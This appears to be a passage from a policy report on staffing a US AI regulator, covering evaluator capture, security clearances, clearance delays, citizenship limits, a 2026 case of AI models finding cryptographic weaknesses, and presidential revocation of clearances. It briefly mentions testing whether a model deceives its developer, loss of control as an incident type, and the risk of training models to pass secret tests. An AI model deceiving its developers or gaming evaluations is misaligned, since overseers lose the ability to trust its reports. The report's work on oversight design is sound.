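Government examiners could read everything inside an AI company and still, like bank examiners, tell the public almost nothing, either to protect trade secrets or because the Secretary of Commerce preferred silence. METR, a voluntary evaluator, has less power than a bank examiner but much more freedom to speak. Congress could combine an examiner's access with METR's freedom by requiring the regulator to publish each assessment within a fixed time, limiting redactions to narrow categories and giving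 the full text to the congressional committees. It could also keep the voluntary evaluators, so that the public could compare their published conclusions with the government's and see whether the government's were unusually mild.

### Which remedies are worth having?

A waiting period deals directly with the hope of a later job. Staff could be barred for six months or a year from working for any developer whose models they had evaluated, but remain free to work anywhere else. This could still deter good applicants, as the limits on utility commissioners apparently did, unless the government paid people while they waited. If 15 of 60 specialists left each year, six months' pay at $292,300 a year would cost about $2.2 million. That seems small compared with the harm one evaluator could do by softening one report. The rule should not stop people from joining universities, charities or foreign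 safety institutes, because Nguyen and colleagues are right that evaluation needs to become a profession, rather than "a waystation to frontier company employment".

Rotating evaluators among developers helps most against personal loyalty. If six evaluators worked at each developer and two moved every year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and four of the six would always have at least a year's experience there. But evaluators would take their knowledge of one developer's secrets to the next. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets, yet a developer might still hire an evaluator mainly for what they had learned about its rivals. This is another reason for the waiting period.

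Published dissents address the deference that Beim described. In 2011 the New York Federal Reserve placed a lawyer, Carmen Segarra, at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said it did so because she had refused, the Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman. If her finding had been filed with her superiors' reply, a later reviewer could have compared them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure that lets staff file a differing professional opinion, which a panel then reviews. An AI regulator should automatically send such opinions to its inspector general and to Congress, since a manager who overruled an evaluator has little reason to publicise it.

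Outside review is the best protection against staff sharing a company's outlook and depending on its information. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve gave a central committee more control over the supervision of the largest banks, partly to compare them with one another. At an AI regulator, a team that is never stationed at any developer could repeat a few evaluations each year and compare how the resident teams judged similar results. There are so few developers that a small team could do this. Where secrecy rules allow, Britain's AI Security Institute could also occasionally repeat a test, much as federal and state examiners take turns examining banks.

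Separating testing from enforcement can also help evaluators keep the cooperation of company employees, who may stop helping a resident evaluator who also decides on penalties. If enforcement lawyers in another office make that decision, the evaluator can stay on reasonable terms with the company, and the lawyers, like those deHaan studied, can build their reputations by winning cases. But evaluators could still protect a company by leaving a problem out of their reports, so the lawyers need access to the raw test results and their own technical adviser to tell them when a result looks worse than the report suggests.

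## Who needs a security clearance, and what does the requirement cost?

An AI regulator's lawyers can only use test results they are legally allowed to read. Most results would be company trade secrets, which officials can read without a security clearance. A smaller share would be classified, and officials would need a clearance to read it. A clearance usually takes months to get and is normally open only to citizens.

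### How clearances work

A security clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. An executive order defines three levels by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Applicants answer a long questionnaire about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance.

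To read a classified file, a person must have a clearance and also need the information for their work, a requirement known as "need to know". For example, an evaluator who tests models for biological risks can't read classified files about submarines, whatever their clearance.

Intelligence agencies further restrict their most sensitive material by dividing it into compartments, each of which requires separate approval. This material, called sensitive compartmented information, mostly concerns how the agencies obtain intelligence. A regulator would often need access to it to learn whether foreign hackers were already looking for a flaw that a model had found, because the answer could expose a source.

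The Energy Department issues its own clearances for nuclear weapons data, which a 1954 law treats as a separate category of secret. Its Q clearance roughly corresponds to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret. A Top Secret clearance from another department doesn't normally give access to weapon designs.

People may read classified material only in approved rooms and on approved computers. Rooms for compartmented information have alarms, guarded entry and protection against eavesdropping, and visitors leave their phones outside. These rules complicate AI testing, because an evaluator can't send a classified question to the developer's ordinary chatbot service. The government needs a copy of the model on a classified computer, and the developer has to trust the government with that copy.

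Normally, only American citizens can hold a clearance. An agency can give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access, usually no higher than Secret and only to information that the government could share with the person's own country.

### Trade secrets and classified information

The government can classify only information that it owns, controls, produced or had someone produce for it. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons, intelligence or weaknesses in security systems. Information can't be classified just because it's dangerous, so if OpenAI's own tests found that a model could help design a virus, the Commerce Department couldn't classify the company's report as Top Secret and forbid OpenAI's employees to discuss it.

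Nuclear weapons data is one exception. Patents are another, because the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an invention kept secret when someone applies to patent it. In 1978 the NSA had such an order issued against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests. The law does not affect a company that keeps a discovery to itself instead of applying for a patent.

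The government can classify what it adds to a company's information, such as intelligence about who might misuse a model, test questions based on secret knowledge, and its own conclusions. For example, the questions in the NSA's benchmark under Executive Order 14409 are secret, and many of the detailed results probably are too, since a list of what a model got right would reveal what the NSA had asked. A developer may therefore know that its model is good at hacking but not be allowed to know why the NSA decided to cover the model. A regulator that wanted to check the NSA's decision would need cleared staff, even if it could read every document the developer had.

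| Task | What the staff mainly read | Who needs a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Write minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Company documents and public comments | Nobody |
| Test whether a model deceives its developer | Unreleased models and training details | Nobody |
| License private assessors | Methods, staff records and finances | Nobody, unless the assessors will do classified work |
| Receive incident reports | Company reports, sometimes with intelligence about an attacker | A few people |
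| Test hacking ability | Ordinary software, or the NSA's benchmark | Those who use the benchmark |
| Test knowledge of nuclear weapons | Weapons data | Nearly everyone involved |
| Judge whether a hostile group could use a model | Intelligence reports | Everyone involved, often with compartmented access |
| Suspend a model | Any of the above | The head, a lawyer and a technical adviser, if the evidence is secret |

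Officials still have to protect trade secrets, and the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold them from the public. The July U.S. House version of the FRONTIER Act relies on this sort of protection. It would limit incident and risk reports to staff with "a specific need to know", and its reporting section doesn't require a clearance. A developer that redacted a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.

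The same bill would let state attorneys general choose to receive the incident and risk reports. That works for reports containing trade secrets, but if federal officials added intelligence to a report, they would have to remove it before sending the report to dozens of state offices.

### How long a clearance takes

From January to March 2026, the fastest 90% of cases across the government took an average of 85 days in the vetting tier that includes Secret and 148 days in the tier that includes Top Secret, against targets of 40 and 75 days. These times, from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, run from the first collection of an applicant's information to the recorded decision.

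Applicants who work for defence contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, reports that their latest average waits were 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret. Those averages include the slowest cases, which explains part of the difference. In both groups, adjudication took longer than investigation.

The government-wide figure for Top Secret was 220 days half a year earlier, so the process has improved a good deal, but the backlog of investigations has grown again since January. The older statistics may also be unreliable. GAO, Congress's audit office, cites a 2023 review which found that several intelligence organisations had recorded or reported their times inaccurately.

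The July FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules. Suppose the office picks its first employees quickly and starts vetting them 30 days after the bill becomes law.

| Stage | Secret tier | Top Secret tier |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start work after a preliminary check | Day 41 | Day 54 |
| Final decision at the government-wide average for the fastest 90% | Day 115 | Day 178 |
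| Final decision at the average for all contractor applicants | Day 227 | Day 273 |

Even without White House review, the office would have to publish its proposals by about day 105 to leave 45 days for public comment and a month to respond to the comments. Employees who need Secret clearances would get them too late to help write the proposals.

Rule-writers can avoid the problem because their work seldom requires classified information. About 80% of new staff start on a preliminary decision, which lets them begin work but not read classified files. That figure comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, and only about half of agencies supplied data for it. The office could meet its deadline with uncleared staff if a few cleared colleagues, perhaps on loan, checked the drafts against what the intelligence agencies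 know.

### Whom a citizenship rule excludes

Many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), by the think tank MacroPolo, examined researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. In 2025 Meta named 11 researchers it had hired for its new superintelligence laboratory, and The New York Times reported that all 11 were immigrants.

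Many foreign-born researchers have become citizens and can hold clearances, though relatives abroad may lengthen the investigation. If half of the 63% with foreign first degrees were now citizens, a blanket clearance requirement would still exclude nearly a third of the top group. The half is an assumption, because MacroPolo counted degrees and did not record citizenship.

For permanent government jobs, the clearance requirement rules out fewer extra candidates than you might expect from these numbers, because the ordinary civil service already hires few non-citizens. It would matter much more for visiting fellows, private assessors and the employees of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), whom the civil service rules don't cover. An SRO that required a clearance for every post would give up its freedom to hire non-citizens, which is one of its advantages over a government agency. Britain's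 standard security check usually depends more on several years of residence than on nationality, so its AI Security Institute can consider foreigners whom an American regulator would have to reject.

### Ways to staff the secret work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires all its employees to hold at least an L clearance. This lets the commission move people freely between tasks, and staff don't have to check which of their colleagues are cleared. The commission can let new employees start before their investigation ends, as long as they have no access to classified material.

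An AI regulator that copied the requirement but not the early start would lose more than 13 person-years of work if 33 evaluators each sat idle for 148 days. That time would be worth about $4.7 million at IFP's estimate of what a technical employee costs. Each evaluator would miss the equivalent of three six-week evaluations. In practice, most of them would take another job rather than wait.

Clearing only a core team would avoid most of this cost. Of the 148 staff in the earlier estimate, the regulator might clear eight evaluators, three people who build tests, four who handle incident reports, three lawyers, the head and a deputy. The other 128 could test models for deception, write rules and supervise assessors without clearances. However, they couldn't check the core team's secret conclusions. The team should therefore be large enough for its members to challenge one another's conclusions,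 and should write an unclassified summary of each secret finding for everyone else.

Interim clearances give temporary access while an investigation continues. They could help the regulator run a secret hacking test in its first months, but they generally don't cover compartmented information or the most sensitive nuclear data. If the investigation finds a serious problem, the government can withdraw the person's access, but that person may already have read classified information.

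The regulator could also clear some company employees, so that the NSA could tell them why a model had failed. Without that explanation, the developer can't fix the weakness. But an employee who knew the secret test questions could help train the next model to pass, and might not be allowed to tell the company's chief executive why a release was at risk.

A private assessor needs a clearance for the firm as well as for its staff. A government body or a contractor with its own clearance has to sponsor the firm, and officials check whether foreign owners could influence it. An independent verification organisation (IVO) whose only customer was an AI developer would probably need the regulator as its sponsor. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles most of this vetting, aims to finish 90% of these company reviews within 14 days of receiving the paperwork. The firm might not have to build a secure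 office. NISPPAC (2026), the government's advisory committee on industrial security, heard in March that some providers now offer shared systems on which small contractors and universities can do secret work.

Another agency can run the secret test and give the regulator the result. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for nuclear queries without sharing the weapons data behind it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a filter based on the list had sorted harmless from worrying conversations with about 96% accuracy in early tests. But the regulator has to trust the other agency unless some of the regulator's own staff are allowed to inspect the test. Khan's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint warns that usable arrangements for clearances and data-sharing between agencies don't yet exist, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

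Clearing only a core team, which could inspect tests at the Energy Department and the NSA, looks better than clearing the regulator's whole staff or no one. The team should be in place before the first emergency, and Congress could help by ordering the security agencies to process the team's clearance applications quickly, as it did for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

### What the bills imply

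Under these bills, who needs a clearance depends mostly on who does the testing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the American AI Security Act would rely on the Energy Department and the NSA, which already have cleared staff. Many of the employees S. 5616 would have borrowed from other agencies would also have had clearances. The House Science Committee's bill of June 2026 would need cleared testers only for its classified evaluations. The July FRONTIER Act's list of required rules includes none on clearances for IVOs.

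The three newest proposals leave most of the practical work to the regulator. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators inside companies would mostly see trade secrets, so few should need clearances. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act or Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a private assessor could find a model acceptable and the government could still stop its release because of intelligence the assessor had never seen.

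### The cryptography discoveries

While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They reported the weaknesses to the government (including the NSA and CAISI), restricted access to the details and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer and that Google was less involved.

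The public heard about the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. Three federal offices said in a joint statement that day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The two messages were compatible, but many people found them hard to reconcile. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and that even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

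If the July FRONTIER Act had been in force, its 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would probably not have applied to the discoveries. They don't seem to fit any of the bill's categories of incident, since nobody had stolen a model's weights, lost control of a model or suffered harm, and no model had deceived its developer. The bill also requires large developers to send a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal models, normally every three months, and a regulator might have first learned of a threat to the world's encryption from one of these. Congress could fix this by requiring a prompt report whenever a model finds a serious weakness in widely used security technology.

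The companies could legally have told anyone at the regulator, because the mathematics was theirs. An uncleared cryptographer could have read the proofs under trade secret law. The head of Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, wrote that he had been briefed but couldn't share all the details (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), which suggests that a regulator could have been briefed too.

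Officials would have needed clearances to learn what the NSA added, such as which military systems depended on the weak methods and whether a foreign service was close to the same discovery. The regulator would have needed both the mathematics and the intelligence to decide whether to restrict the models. Six cleared people would probably have been enough: the head, a deputy, two cryptographers, an evaluator to check whether other models could repeat the discovery, and a lawyer. They would have needed their clearances in advance, because at the recent average processing time, someone who applied for Top Secret in early July would have received it around the start of December, when the warning came out.

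Without helping an attacker, the regulator could have named the types of encryption to replace, said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and set dates for the change. It would have had to withhold the proofs and the prompts that led to them. Deciding when to publish is harder, because defenders get more time from an early warning but rivals also learn that there is something to find. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

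The regulator could also have published what the government asked the companies to do. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause but doesn't know whether every company complied. The NSA disputed such reports on December 8 (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Publishing a dated order with its legal basis would have settled what the NSA asked for without revealing any mathematics.

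### When secrecy hides the reasons

VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without telling the public, and compares the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime. He thinks the government handled the cryptography problem well, but outsiders can't check whether he is right. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks for a public framework in statute so that companies and their customers can "understand the rules of the road".

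Supporters of secret review can fairly argue that some test results are too dangerous to publish, and that courts can still review a decision based on secret evidence. Federal judges and members of Congress can read classified material without a clearance, though congressional staff need one.

A developer may be unable to answer classified evidence that it can't see. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond. An AI statute could go further and require a summary of the classified evidence detailed enough for the developer to answer. If no useful summary is possible, a court could appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to challenge the government's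 case, much as the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance can call on outside experts.

Courts can sometimes decide cases without relying on secret evidence. When TikTok challenged the law that forced its sale, the government submitted classified material, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 without using that material. A regulator that wants its orders to hold up in court should rely mainly on evidence it can show the developer, and use secret intelligence only where necessary.

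### When the president withdraws a clearance

The president controls access to classified information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review the Navy's reasons for denying a clearance to Thomas Egan, who lost his job at a submarine base as a result. The Court traced the president's power over classified information to the role of commander in chief and said that courts should hesitate to interfere "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

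Removal protection is therefore incomplete for any official whose work requires a clearance. Even if Congress managed to shield a director of testing from dismissal, the president could still withdraw the director's clearance. The director would keep the title and salary but could not read classified evidence. If the statute made a clearance a condition of the job, the director could lose the job too.

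President Trump revoked many security clearances in 2025. On his first day he revoked those of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop, and he later revoked those of political opponents and lawyers. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency and had contradicted him about the 2020 election. He also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned a week later. A private assessor whose report angered the White House could face the same pressure, since every cleared employee would be at risk of losing their clearance.

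Experts serving in government have also lost their clearances. In August 2025 Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of abusing the public's trust. They included Vinh Nguyen, an AI expert and the NSA's chief data scientist.

Defenders of presidential control argue that someone has to be able to cut off a dangerous person at once, which supports suspending access quickly but doesn't rule out reviewing the reasons afterwards. They also argue that a judge can't easily weigh the risk of espionage, but most people who lose clearances do so for ordinary reasons, such as debts or undeclared foreign contacts.

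Courts do sometimes hear constitutional challenges to the loss of a clearance. In December 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to restore access for Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer, after he argued that Trump had punished him for representing his clients. Judges disagree about how far *Egan* allows such claims, so an evaluator shouldn't count on winning one.

Under *Egan*, Congress can provide for review of clearance decisions. A federal law already forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for lawful whistleblowing and lets employees appeal. Congress could extend that protection to evaluators who report an unwelcome test result, and require the agency to give written reasons for any revocation within a few days and send them to the intelligence committees. A president might claim that the Constitution lets him ignore these limits, so it would be safer to require clearances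 for as few jobs as possible and to guarantee that anyone who loses one can move to unclassified work at the same pay. The president could then remove at most 20 people from their usual work by revoking clearances, rather than all 148.
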